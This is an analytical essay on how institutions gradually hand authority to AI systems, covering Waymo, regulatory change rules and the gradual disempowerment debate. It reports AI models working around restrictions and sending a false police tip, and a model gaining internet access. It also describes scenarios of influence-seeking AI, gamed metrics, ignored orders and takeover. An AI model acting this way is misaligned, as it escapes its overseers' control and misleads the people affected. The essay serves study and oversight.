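Institutions sometimes take authority back. The clearest recent case is California's ban on Waymo's driverless taxis using freeways. Waymo expands in steps, from trials on closed courses to phased testing on public roads, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). It began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enlarged the area where its cars could drive that same month, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

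MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo paused freeway trips in four cities in May 2026 while it worked on how its cars responded to construction zones. It resumed the trips in late July after updating its software. In August, another state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, was still dealing with Waymo's expansion. Its letter (CPUC, 2026) covers Waymo's requests concerning a larger service area and a new type of vehicle.

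On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. A video of an officer swerving to slow it down spread widely. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, six days after the first incident.

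The ban left most of the service in place. Waymo could still carry passengers on surface streets and test its cars on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), rules adopted in April let the department restrict where a company's cars drive, how fast they go and how many there are. The department can therefore limit a permit without cancelling it.

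The ban made trips longer for some riders, and Waymo also suspended its freeway service in other states. Safety could suffer if riders switch to human drivers, since Waymo says its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes. But that figure covers all its driverless miles, so it may not hold for freeways. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can deal safely with construction zones and emergency vehicles.

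Anthropic took longer to react to a problem with its own models. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Detecting and reporting this took two months, a delay the police called unacceptable, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It can still test models offline, though probably less realistically.

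OpenAI stopped more of its work. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In a future incident, noticing the problem and deciding to give the order would probably take much longer than carrying it out.

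### What made these reversals possible

In all three cases, people could point to something that had gone wrong, and someone had the power to order a halt. For Waymo that was the DMV, and for Anthropic and OpenAI it was the company itself.

All three also had a fallback. Waymo's cars could take slower roads, and Anthropic could test its models offline. OpenAI could wait, because customers don't depend on a model that is still in training. Bainbridge similarly distinguished processes that people can shut down with little loss from those they have to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight, and emergency triage is closer to the second kind.

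These reversals don't show that an institution can take back everything it has handed over. Waymo lost access to freeways after about a year but continued to operate on other streets. The three cases also can't show how often reversals succeed, because an institution that wants to withdraw a system but can't may never say so.

When authority builds up slowly, there is often no event that would prompt a reversal. The hospital system's share of triage decisions passed 50 percent at an ordinary committee meeting. But small incidents can prompt a reversal if somebody counts them. The DMV based its order on "recurring incursions" into construction zones, not only on the three cars near Burlingame. Waymo's federal recall report in June had already described more than a dozen such incursions.

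Some people take authority back without any incident. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used AI to detect polyps. Most of those late in their careers had stopped using it because its frequent alerts distracted them and they saw little benefit. Several tried it again every few months and still found it disruptive. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. These doctors and operators could do the work themselves and switch the machine off without asking a committee. The early-career doctors relied on the AI more, so they may find it harder to give up later.

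Extending a system's authority one approval at a time doesn't remove anyone's formal power to stop it, but it can divide that power among different people. Each manager may be able to cancel the extension she approved, while nobody has the job of cancelling them all. The people who see a problem may also lack the power to act on it. Utah's licensing board called for a suspension but couldn't impose one, and state officials refused.

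A working alternative is the hardest of these conditions to restore. At its next meeting, a board can give somebody the power to stop the system, and it can decide that passing 50 percent will trigger a review, but it can't find and train 56 claims examiners that quickly. An institution that wants to be able to withdraw a system has to keep paying for the alternative while the system works well and the expense looks wasteful.

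## What it would take for this to threaten human control of society

If the invented hospital can no longer run triage without its AI system, its patients and staff have a serious problem, but the country doesn't. Other hospitals can take patients, regulators can intervene, and people who come to harm can sue. The five-premise argument about the hospital shows only how one institution can reach a state it would once have refused. An argument that people could lose control of society needs several more premises:

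1. Most of the institutions that matter hand over real authority to AI systems in the same period.
2. Competition punishes those that hold back.
3. The institutions depend on a few suppliers, so they go wrong together.
4. Courts, voters and markets fail to correct them.
5. People can't regain their influence later.
6. The institutions then serve people badly.

Without competition and shared suppliers, it is hard to see why so many institutions would hand over authority together, though neither is strictly necessary. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step in such an argument needs its own support, because evidence of serious harm doesn't establish a complete path to catastrophe.

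### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI improves incrementally, without any system having to seize power.

The paper's central idea is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. People control institutions openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions can't run without them. Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* argues that civilisation fits human interests mostly because people are useful to it. If machines can do the same work more cheaply, people become less useful.

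In the economy, people who lose their wages also lose the power to strike and much of their say over what companies produce. In culture, ideas that ruined the people who held them used to die out with those people, but machines could keep spreading them. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Political scientists have described something similar in "rentier states", which get their revenue from oil or other resources. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state's source of revenue doesn't determine how it treats its citizens.

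Kulveit and colleagues expect these losses to reinforce each other. A company that replaces its workers can spend some of the savings on lobbying and advertising, which makes the next replacement easier. People might try to protect their economic position through politics, but their political influence would be shrinking too. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think the loss could become effectively irreversible.

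The strength of this argument depends on how much institutions treat people well because they need them. Most rich countries look after retired people, who do little paid work. This suggests law and conscience matter too, although retired people vote and have children who work.

### Slow decline or sudden collapse

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two routes to a similar end, a slow decline and a sudden collapse. The decline happens because machine learning is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. For example, an automated police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. People would notice such problems and fix the measures for a while, but eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct.

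The collapse involves AI systems that seek influence. They would do well in training because behaving well is a good way to gain it. They would make themselves useful until a war, cyberattack or natural disaster set off a chain of failures from which people couldn't recover. Christiano adds that people could also lose control quietly. For example, military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

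*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a triggering event brings it down. The paper's example is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and rights violations. A cyberattack cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, and governments that no longer trust each other go to war.

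Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the spread of COVID-19. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because societies recovered from it.

| | Kulveit and colleagues | Christiano | Kasirzadeh |
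|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Institutions need people less | Systems pursue measurable goals, and some seek influence | Separate AI harms compound |
| Must AI systems seek power? | No | Only for the sudden collapse | No |
| Ending | People keep formal authority but lose influence | Slow decline, sudden collapse or both | A trigger causes collapse |

The differences affect which precautions would help. A hospital whose nurses can still run triage by hand would cope better with the shocks that Christiano and Kasirzadeh describe. That ability would help less against the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the hospital might be unable to afford to bring its nurses back while its competitors used machines.

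### Why institutions might drift together

Suppose ten hospitals each have a 20 percent chance of becoming unable to manage without AI. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten become unable to do so is about one in ten million. If the hospitals face the same pressures and buy the same system, that chance could be close to 20 percent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that humanity's resilience has depended on having many parts that fail for different reasons.

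Competition is one pressure that institutions could share. If human claims examiners add 3 percent to the price of a policy and customers buy the cheapest one, an insurer that keeps its examiners will lose business, even if every insurer would rather keep them. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that resist such pressure to lose out to those that don't.

But competition also discourages careless delegation. An insurer whose system pays fraudulent claims will lose money, and its rivals will learn from that. The danger is greatest where an institution can profit from a system that serves people badly, for instance by wrongly refusing claims from customers who rarely appeal. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a similar possibility where teams of people and AI systems win because they are more efficient, even though their work fits human values less well.

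Many institutions also face little competition, and governments can impose the same rule on every competitor. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) expects AI to spread at different speeds because the European Union, China and the United States regulate it so differently, and criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming a fairly uniform rollout. Christiano expected some states to slow down, but thought they would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. Both could be right, since falling a little behind in automated triage is less risky for a country than falling a little behind in automated defence.

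Removing competition wouldn't necessarily remove the risk, because a single system might produce the same result without it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a theoretical argument that even a system whose goal of human welfare was correctly specified could have reason to leave people with authority in form only, because it would count their power to override it as a drawback.

### When everyone buys from the same company

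A shared supplier can make thousands of institutions fail at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. Most were working again within about a week, because the fault was obvious and people knew how to fix it. A shared error in judgment, such as underestimating how serious chest pain is in young women, could last much longer.

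Buying AI systems from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

One advantage of sharing a supplier is that a single correction can reach every customer. If a thousand hospitals use the same triage system, somebody can pool their records and find a rare error that no single hospital would notice. So concentration is most dangerous when nobody outside the supplier can examine the pooled results or require a correction.

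### Courts, voters and markets

Outside institutions do correct automated decisions, though often late. From 2016, the Australian government used an automated method, later known as Robodebt, to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits. The method estimated their fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income. In 2019 a court declared a debt calculated this way unlawful, and the government later refunded hundreds of thousands of people. California's regulator took six days to bar Waymo from freeways. In both cases people could see what had gone wrong and explain it to someone with the power to stop it.

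Those conditions are harder to meet when each of a system's decisions is defensible on its own. A patient who waits too long because of a reasonable-looking triage decision may never know that she has a case. Customers can't leave a bad provider if they can't tell that it is bad, or if all its competitors use the same system.

Jedlička mainly objects that both Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows the decline. He expects people to resist, as Hollywood writers did when they went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, another critic asks what would stop politicians from winning elections by campaigning against the trend.

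Kulveit and colleagues would answer that companies profiting from automation will use their money to influence politics and public opinion. Such spending may weaken resistance, but it wouldn't necessarily defeat it. Jedlička's own historical examples don't show that resistance would succeed, either. He cites the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

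### AI companies as the most consequential case

AI companies' models write code, do research and review other models' work. A flaw in a hospital's triage system affects that hospital's patients, but a flaw that a model introduces into the training of its successor may reach every institution that uses the new model. This could threaten human control even if most of society hadn't gradually handed over authority first. Christiano notes that if AI progressed fast enough, the basic problems he describes would be much the same but would occur inside an AI lab instead of across the world.

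Anthropic's documents show delegation growing, at least in programming. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). They reported using Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. Newer models can do more, and Anthropic's staff stepped in less often while Claude worked over the rest of that year.

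Companies have begun to delegate review as well, using AI reviewers that can approve a coding agent's actions. None of this means that models decide what research to do or whether a new model is safe to release, because a company could delegate nearly all its programming and still make those decisions itself.

The danger is that people make those decisions based on work they no longer check. Suppose a new model has 100 flaws, an AI reviewer catches 90, and staff who examine the model independently catch half of the rest, leaving five. If staff read only the reviewer's summary, ten remain, even though the same people sign the release. The reviewer will catch fewer than 90 if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model it reviews, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest it might.

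The danger is greater if the companies' models tend to seek influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce this tendency, but he argues that people can suppress it only while they understand the models better than the models understand the tests. Once people need AI to check the models, the AI doing the checking may also seek influence.

AI companies can still stop, as Anthropic and OpenAI showed in the autumn of 2026. But OpenAI's pause lasted only eleven days, so it shows little about whether a company would accept a delay of months while its rivals continued.

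### Whether a well-behaved system would change the conclusion

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the strongest case against the thesis. He argues that handing decisions to AI could increase people's control over what happens to them. Somebody who hires a good lawyer makes fewer decisions about her lawsuit but is more likely to get the result she wants. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the lawyer is a subordinate whose α is close to 1. *Who's in Charge?* likewise judges deference to an AI by whether it distorts people's beliefs, values or actions, rather than treating it as harmful in itself.

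Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI (systems whose aims differ from those of the people they serve) or end with a few people in control. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Governments could also tax whatever AI systems earned. Losing wages would be terrible for people who own nothing and live under a government that won't tax, but humanity as a whole would still be in charge.

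Kulveit has replied that property and taxes both rely on the state, so everything would depend on the state continuing to serve people. He also doubts that formal ownership guarantees control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. The example supports his thesis less than it appears to, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious to everyone.

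Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit agrees that AI that carried out humanity's considered wishes would solve the problem, but he uses the word for systems that do what their developers want and resolve conflicts tolerably well. Even under this modest definition, Davidson is much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI systems that seek power, so they also disagree about the risk itself.

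They also disagree about whether leaders would let it happen. Davidson points out that a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and that with truthful AI advisers they should be able to see the danger and agree to avoid it. One of the paper's authors answers, in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, that even perfectly loyal AI representatives might fail to solve such problems. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might only find cleverer ways to threaten each other. He isn't certain, and says it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

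Another objection is that the thesis overestimates how much influence people have now. Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), examined 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence on the outcome, although they usually wanted the same thing as the rich. If so, people have less influence to lose but are also less able to stop further losses. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that AI threatens the extent to which today's institutions serve people, not that those institutions are just.

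Commenting on Kulveit's announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett suggests that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good. He compares it to industrialisation weakening the aristocracy, which few people regret. But the aristocracy's power passed largely to other people, so whether the comparison holds depends on who or what would benefit this time.

Davidson's remaining argument is that a gradual process leaves time to respond, and that people will understand the problem better once it has begun. That is a good reason not to settle every detail now. But the insurer with four examiners for 6,000 claims a week could understand its problem fully and still need years to solve it.

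## How safety regulators treat a long series of small changes

Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants have dealt with long series of small changes for decades. Companies change their products too often for any agency to review every change in full, so regulators in all three fields let many small changes go ahead with little outside review. They need a rule for which version of a product to use as the baseline when judging the next change. If the baseline moves after every change, a product can drift as far as the hospital's triage system did, but if it never moves, the agency has to keep reopening questions it has already settled.

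### Medical devices and their predecessors

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions about safety or effectiveness. A device without a predicate can go through the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence that they are safe and effective.

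Once the FDA has cleared a device, another maker can use it as a predicate, the existing device to which a new one is compared. The new device, once cleared, can then serve as a predicate itself. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced an artificial hip back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The FDA cleared the hip through these comparisons, without requiring a clinical trial of the hip itself. Its maker recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed a second operation.

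A maker that changes its own medical device must apply for a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, or if it is a major change in the intended use. Under the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the maker should compare the changed device with the version in its most recent clearance, even if it has made other changes since. It should apply if the changes together meet either condition, even if none would alone.

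This is a cumulative test, but the baseline resets at each clearance. Suppose a program for reading scans catches 95 percent of tumours, and a fall of more than 3 percentage points counts as significant. Each of four updates lowers the rate by 1 point. The maker can release the first three without applying for clearance, but it has to apply for the fourth, which brings the total fall to 4 points. If the FDA clears the program at 91 percent because it has improved in other ways, the next three updates can lower the rate to 88 percent without another application. The FDA has had one chance to stop the decline, and a pure step test would have given it none, but nobody is required to compare the 88 percent with the original 95.

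The maker also judges whether it has crossed the threshold. If it decides that it hasn't, it can record its reasons in a "letter to file", as the National Law Review explains, and an FDA inspector may or may not read the letter later. When the maker does apply, the FDA asks it to describe relevant changes since the last clearance, including those that didn't need approval. If the maker has kept good records, the agency can then see how much the device has changed.

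### How far the chains of AI devices have wandered

The FDA last updated its public list of AI-enabled devices on 4 September, according to its *CDRH New* (2026) page. IntuitionLabs, a company that tabulated the list, found that 1,553 of the 1,614 devices, or about 96 percent, entered the market through 510(k), which compares a new device with an earlier one. Another 40 came through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval.

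*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced the predicates, or earlier devices, behind AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021, and found that more than a third originated from devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task changed frequently along the chain of predicates. The study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components. That is mildly reassuring, but a hospital that misses a tumour may never learn that the software contributed.

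*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at 98 programs that help radiologists triage, detect or diagnose. It found no mismatch in function along the chain of predicates for 73 programs, mostly for triage. The other 25, which help with diagnosis, all traced back to two devices, one for breast lesions and one for bone fractures. Transpara, a breast cancer program, used the fracture program as its predicate and then became the most common predicate for later breast programs. A program for detecting collapsed lungs also used a fracture program as its predicate.

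A program with a mismatched predicate may still work well. The FDA can require performance data in a 510(k) application, and a maker can test a breast program on breast images whatever its predicate does. But the FDA then learns little from comparing the program with its predicate, because an error rate that is tolerable for wrist fractures may be far too high for cancer. None of the 25 diagnostic programs led back through its chain of predicates to a triage program, so the FDA's categories apparently did more to stop software moving from sorting scans to diagnosing them than to stop it moving between organs.

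Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that substantial equivalence is incompatible with machine learning and that AI should have its own regulatory regime. Kim uses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, as one example of what comparison with a predecessor can miss. The Therac-25 reused software from an earlier machine, which had hardware interlocks that stopped dangerous doses, so its software errors did little harm. The Therac-25 had fewer interlocks and relied on software instead. Reusing the old software and reducing the interlocks might each have looked acceptable, but together they caused massive overdoses in several patients, killing some of them.

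### Approving a device's future changes

Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a series of changes to a medical device in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker of an AI device sets out the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. Utah's phases for AI prescribing work similarly, but a device plan has to specify the required results.

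The FDA recommends, but does not require, an assessment of accumulated change. It issued final guidance in December 2024 and replaced it in August 2025 with the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the 2024 text, the FDA recommended testing each modified version against both the original device and the last modified version. This guards against the weaknesses that Feng, Emerson and Simon found in simulations of a moving baseline and a fixed one.

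The maker should also explain how each modification affects the others and describe their cumulative impact. This covers interactions better than a step test could, but it is a forecast, because the maker has to write it before making any of the modifications. The FDA tries to keep the forecast manageable by recommending that makers propose only a limited number of specific modifications, all of which must stay within the device's intended use.

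Congress also anticipated that these modifications could change the baseline for comparing new devices. Under the U.S. Code, only the version the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan can serve as a predicate, so another maker can't claim equivalence to a modified version that the FDA has never cleared.

The protection ends once the FDA clears a later application that includes the modifications, because the modified device can then become a predicate. At that point the FDA asks for a summary of the modifications and the device's current performance, but it doesn't intend to review again whether the modifications were adequate. This saves work if the original plan was sound, but if the plan's tests were too weak, other devices may be compared against one whose modifications were poorly tested.

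### The Boeing 737 MAX

An aircraft's type certificate records that its design meets the airworthiness rules. A manufacturer that changes the design can usually apply to amend the certificate instead of applying for a new one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967, and in March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of the aircraft, by amending the same certificate.

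The changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, determines which safety standards apply to an amended design. In general, the changed parts and anything they affect must meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies. Unaffected parts can keep to older standards. Changed parts can too if the change isn't significant, or if meeting the newer standard would be impractical or add little to safety. To decide whether a change is significant, the FAA must consider it together with all previous relevant design changes. If a design has changed so much that it needs a substantially complete investigation, it requires a new certificate.

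The FAA already had a cumulative test, which helped decide which standards applied. The test didn't ensure that anybody examined how old and new parts would work together, and the exceptions meant old standards could still apply. Boeing obtained an exception from newer standards on pilot alerts after arguing that full compliance would be impractical.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made its nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Originally, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, needed two different kinds of sensor reading to activate, and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The new version could move the stabiliser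 by up to 2.5 degrees at a time in response to a single sensor, and could activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

Engineers use "authority" to mean how far a system can move a control surface. The authority of MCAS had more than quadrupled, and one of the conditions restricting the system had been removed. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft until they crashed, killing 346 people.

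The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA detailing the 2016 expansion of MCAS. FAA flight test staff knew about the expansion, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements said they didn't. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had found that the FAA and Boeing followed the changed product process. It also found that the process worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with cumulative effects, the integration of systems or human factors. Boeing's submissions never evaluated MCAS as a complete function, and the relevant information was scattered across many documents.

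Boeing's safety tests were piecemeal too. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the company had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake, but hadn't simulated the other alarms that the same faulty sensor would set off. In the accidents, the crews had to deal with all of them at once.

Boeing benefited from describing MCAS as a modification of something familiar. The House transportation committee's 2020 report quotes minutes of a 2013 meeting where Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They proposed covering it under the name of an existing system. A company can therefore choose a baseline out of self-interest, because a change looks smaller when compared with a predecessor that has a similar name.

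The FAA had also handed over much of the review. It lets some of a manufacturer's employees check compliance on its behalf because it could hardly hire enough engineers to check everything itself. According to the inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA kept formal authority over the certificate, but Boeing gained more of the real authority over its contents.

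A rule about cumulative change wouldn't have solved everything. Relying on one sensor was a poor design even for a single change. The rule would also have depended on the regulator being told about each change, and Boeing later admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Congress addressed several of these problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without direct pilot input. The FAA approves the individual manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and it must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates findings about that feature. The Act also required the FAA to begin revising its process for evaluating changes so that reviewers would consider the whole aircraft,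 but it didn't rewrite the changed product rule itself.

Congress also set a limit on inherited standards. After two years, the FAA could no longer certify a large airliner that didn't meet the newer standards for pilot alerts. Two more versions of the MAX were still uncertified by then. Congress exempted them in December 2022, but Boeing had to ask for the exemption in public and add safety features in return.

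### Nuclear plants and the minimal increase

The operator of a US nuclear plant maintains a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and its procedures and examines the accidents the plant must withstand. In 1962 the agency that preceded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule, 10 CFR 50.59, that lets operators change some of what the report describes without prior approval. The NRC (1997) said the rule determines when a change needs its approval, not whether the change is safe.

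*Changes, tests, and experiments*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an operator to get approval for a change that would more than minimally increase the frequency or consequences of an accident analysed in the safety report. The same applies to malfunctions of important safety equipment. It also requires approval if the change could cause a new type of accident, or if it would exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material.

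The baseline is the report as updated, and the rule treats changes that operators have already evaluated as part of the report, even before the next official update. So the baseline moves after every change, as it did for the hospital's committee, and the rule doesn't require operators to add up the minimal increases.

The effect of a long series of changes depends on how the operator measures "minimal". The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, wrote guidelines that the NRC endorsed in 2000. Where an operator can calculate the frequency of an accident, the guidelines generally treat an increase of up to 10 percent as minimal. Eight successive 10 percent increases would more than double the frequency, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.14. A change that moves an accident into a more frequent category still needs approval, which limits the growth.

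Under the guidelines, a change may increase the calculated radiation dose from an accident by at most 10 percent of the remaining margin between that dose and the regulatory limit. Suppose the calculated dose is 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) and the limit is 25. The first change can add 2 rem, a tenth of the 20 rem margin, and the second can add only 1.8 because the margin has shrunk to 18. After ten changes of the largest permitted size, the dose is about 18 rem, and it never reaches 25 no matter how many more follow. The dose must also stay below the NRC's own review guideline for that accident, which often stops the series much sooner.

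This test restricts the size of each step, and the allowed step shrinks as the total approaches a limit, so the test controls the total even though the baseline moves. It works because regulators had set the limit beforehand. The design limits for the barriers are simpler. An operator can approach one through many small changes, but needs approval for any change that would cross it, however small.

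Operators must also keep a written evaluation of each change to the plant itself until the licence ends, but records of changes to procedures for only five years. They must send the NRC a summary of both at least every two years. Someone could use these documents to reconstruct the whole series of changes to the plant, though perhaps not the full reasons for older changes to procedures. The hospital's committee would have needed similarly lasting records to compare what it approved the sixth time with how things stood on the first day.

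Keeping a good record doesn't help if practice departs from it. In 1995 it emerged that staff at Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut had routinely moved the entire core into the spent fuel pool during refuelling, although the analysis in the plant's safety report treated this as an abnormal event. The discovery led the NRC to question how the rule was working, and in 1999 it adopted the "minimal increase" wording and clarified the criteria. However the rule is worded, it can't help with a change that the operator never evaluates.

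A newer set of rules for commercial reactors relies more directly on a fixed threshold. *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows a change without approval only if, among other conditions, it doesn't turn a previously insignificant sequence of events into one that counts as significant for risk. Each small change in a series would meet this condition until one crossed the threshold.

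In July 2026 the NRC proposed loosening the older rule. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), operators could use calculated risk to show that an increase is minimal, and could change some methods of analysis that now need the NRC's approval. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that the NRC would approve an operator's process for checking its models instead of reviewing each model. The NRC's chairman hoped to present a final rule to the commissioners around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

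The proposal could make accumulated change easier to see. One of the permitted measures is core damage frequency, which covers the whole plant, so an operator could compare today's figure with the one from ten years ago. NRC guidance on risk-based licence changes already includes a similar check, allowing increases in core damage frequency of between one in a million and one in 100,000 a year only if the plant's total stays below about one in 10,000 a year. But if operators compared each change only with the previous state, the calculation would just give them a more precise test of each step. They would also rely more on their own models, with less outside review of each one.

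### What a safety rule leaves out

The regimes differ most in what they would let through:

| Regime | What the next change is compared with | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New medical device | A predicate | A device much worse than its predicate | Drift along a chain of predicates |
| Change to a cleared device | The last version the FDA cleared | Changes that add up between clearances | Drift from one clearance to the next |
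| Change control plan | The original and the last modified version | Drift and interactions among planned changes | Effects that the maker didn't forecast |
| Amended aircraft design | The certified design, with earlier relevant changes | Changed parts that rely on outdated standards | How a function spread over many documents behaves |
| Nuclear plant | The safety report, including recent changes | Large single increases and breaches of fixed limits | Slow growth below the limits, and unrecorded practice |

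Regulators designed all of these comparisons to control danger, and regulators consider who makes a decision only where that affects the danger. If a company sold software to advise radiologists and then wanted it to report scans without them, the company would almost certainly need a new clearance, because the intended use would have changed. But if the radiologists stopped checking the advice, the company would have changed nothing and would have no reason to apply. It would also have no reason to apply if a hospital sent the software ten times as many scans.

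The nuclear rule comes closer to tracking authority because it covers changes to procedures, including the operator actions and response times that the safety report assumes. If a plant gave software a task that the report assigned to a person, it would therefore have to evaluate the change. The evaluation would establish whether the change made accidents more likely or more harmful, but not whether people should keep doing the task for other reasons.

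Authority is also harder to measure than a radiation dose. The hospital could count the share of triage decisions its system makes, but that count would give a sprained ankle the same weight as a heart attack. Engineers could measure MCAS's authority exactly, in degrees of movement, but even that measure left out how often the software could activate and how many sensors it needed.

The FDA is still working out how to regulate AI agents. In a discussion paper on generative AI devices, it asked for comments on agents, among other topics, by 19 October (FDA, 2026). The agency could require makers to report changes in how much a person has to review, but even a very good safety rule might not limit the total change.

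Suppose the hospital's triage system makes fewer mistakes than the nurses, and each extension reduces the number of patients harmed. A fixed baseline, a review of the whole system and perfect records would then all support approving each extension, until no nurse on the staff could do triage. Patients might be better off for years, and the accident figures wouldn't show the loss of the nurses' skill until the system failed.

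## Which review designs detect the total

A hospital can follow a rule that limits danger and still approve every extension of an AI system's authority until none of its nurses can do triage. An institution that also wants to know how much authority it has handed over needs a review designed to find out. Most of the eight available designs are old ideas from auditing, budgeting and computer security. Some examine what the institution has permitted, and others examine what happens in practice, such as whether the nurses still check anything.

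To compare them, suppose the invented hospital's committee approved one extension every six months, beginning on the first day. Each extension raised the system's share of triage decisions by 15 points, so six extensions took it from 0 to 90 percent. The hospital wanted the share to stay at or below 50 percent.

### Comparing each request with the first day

A fixed baseline is a record of how the institution worked before the first extension. If reviewers compare every request with that record, the fourth triggers the alarm because it would bring the total rise to 60 points.

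The institution has to record the baseline early. If the hospital first measured the system's share after the second approval, its baseline would be 30 percent. The fourth and fifth requests would then appear to bring the total rise to 30 and 45 points, and the sixth would be the first to fail.

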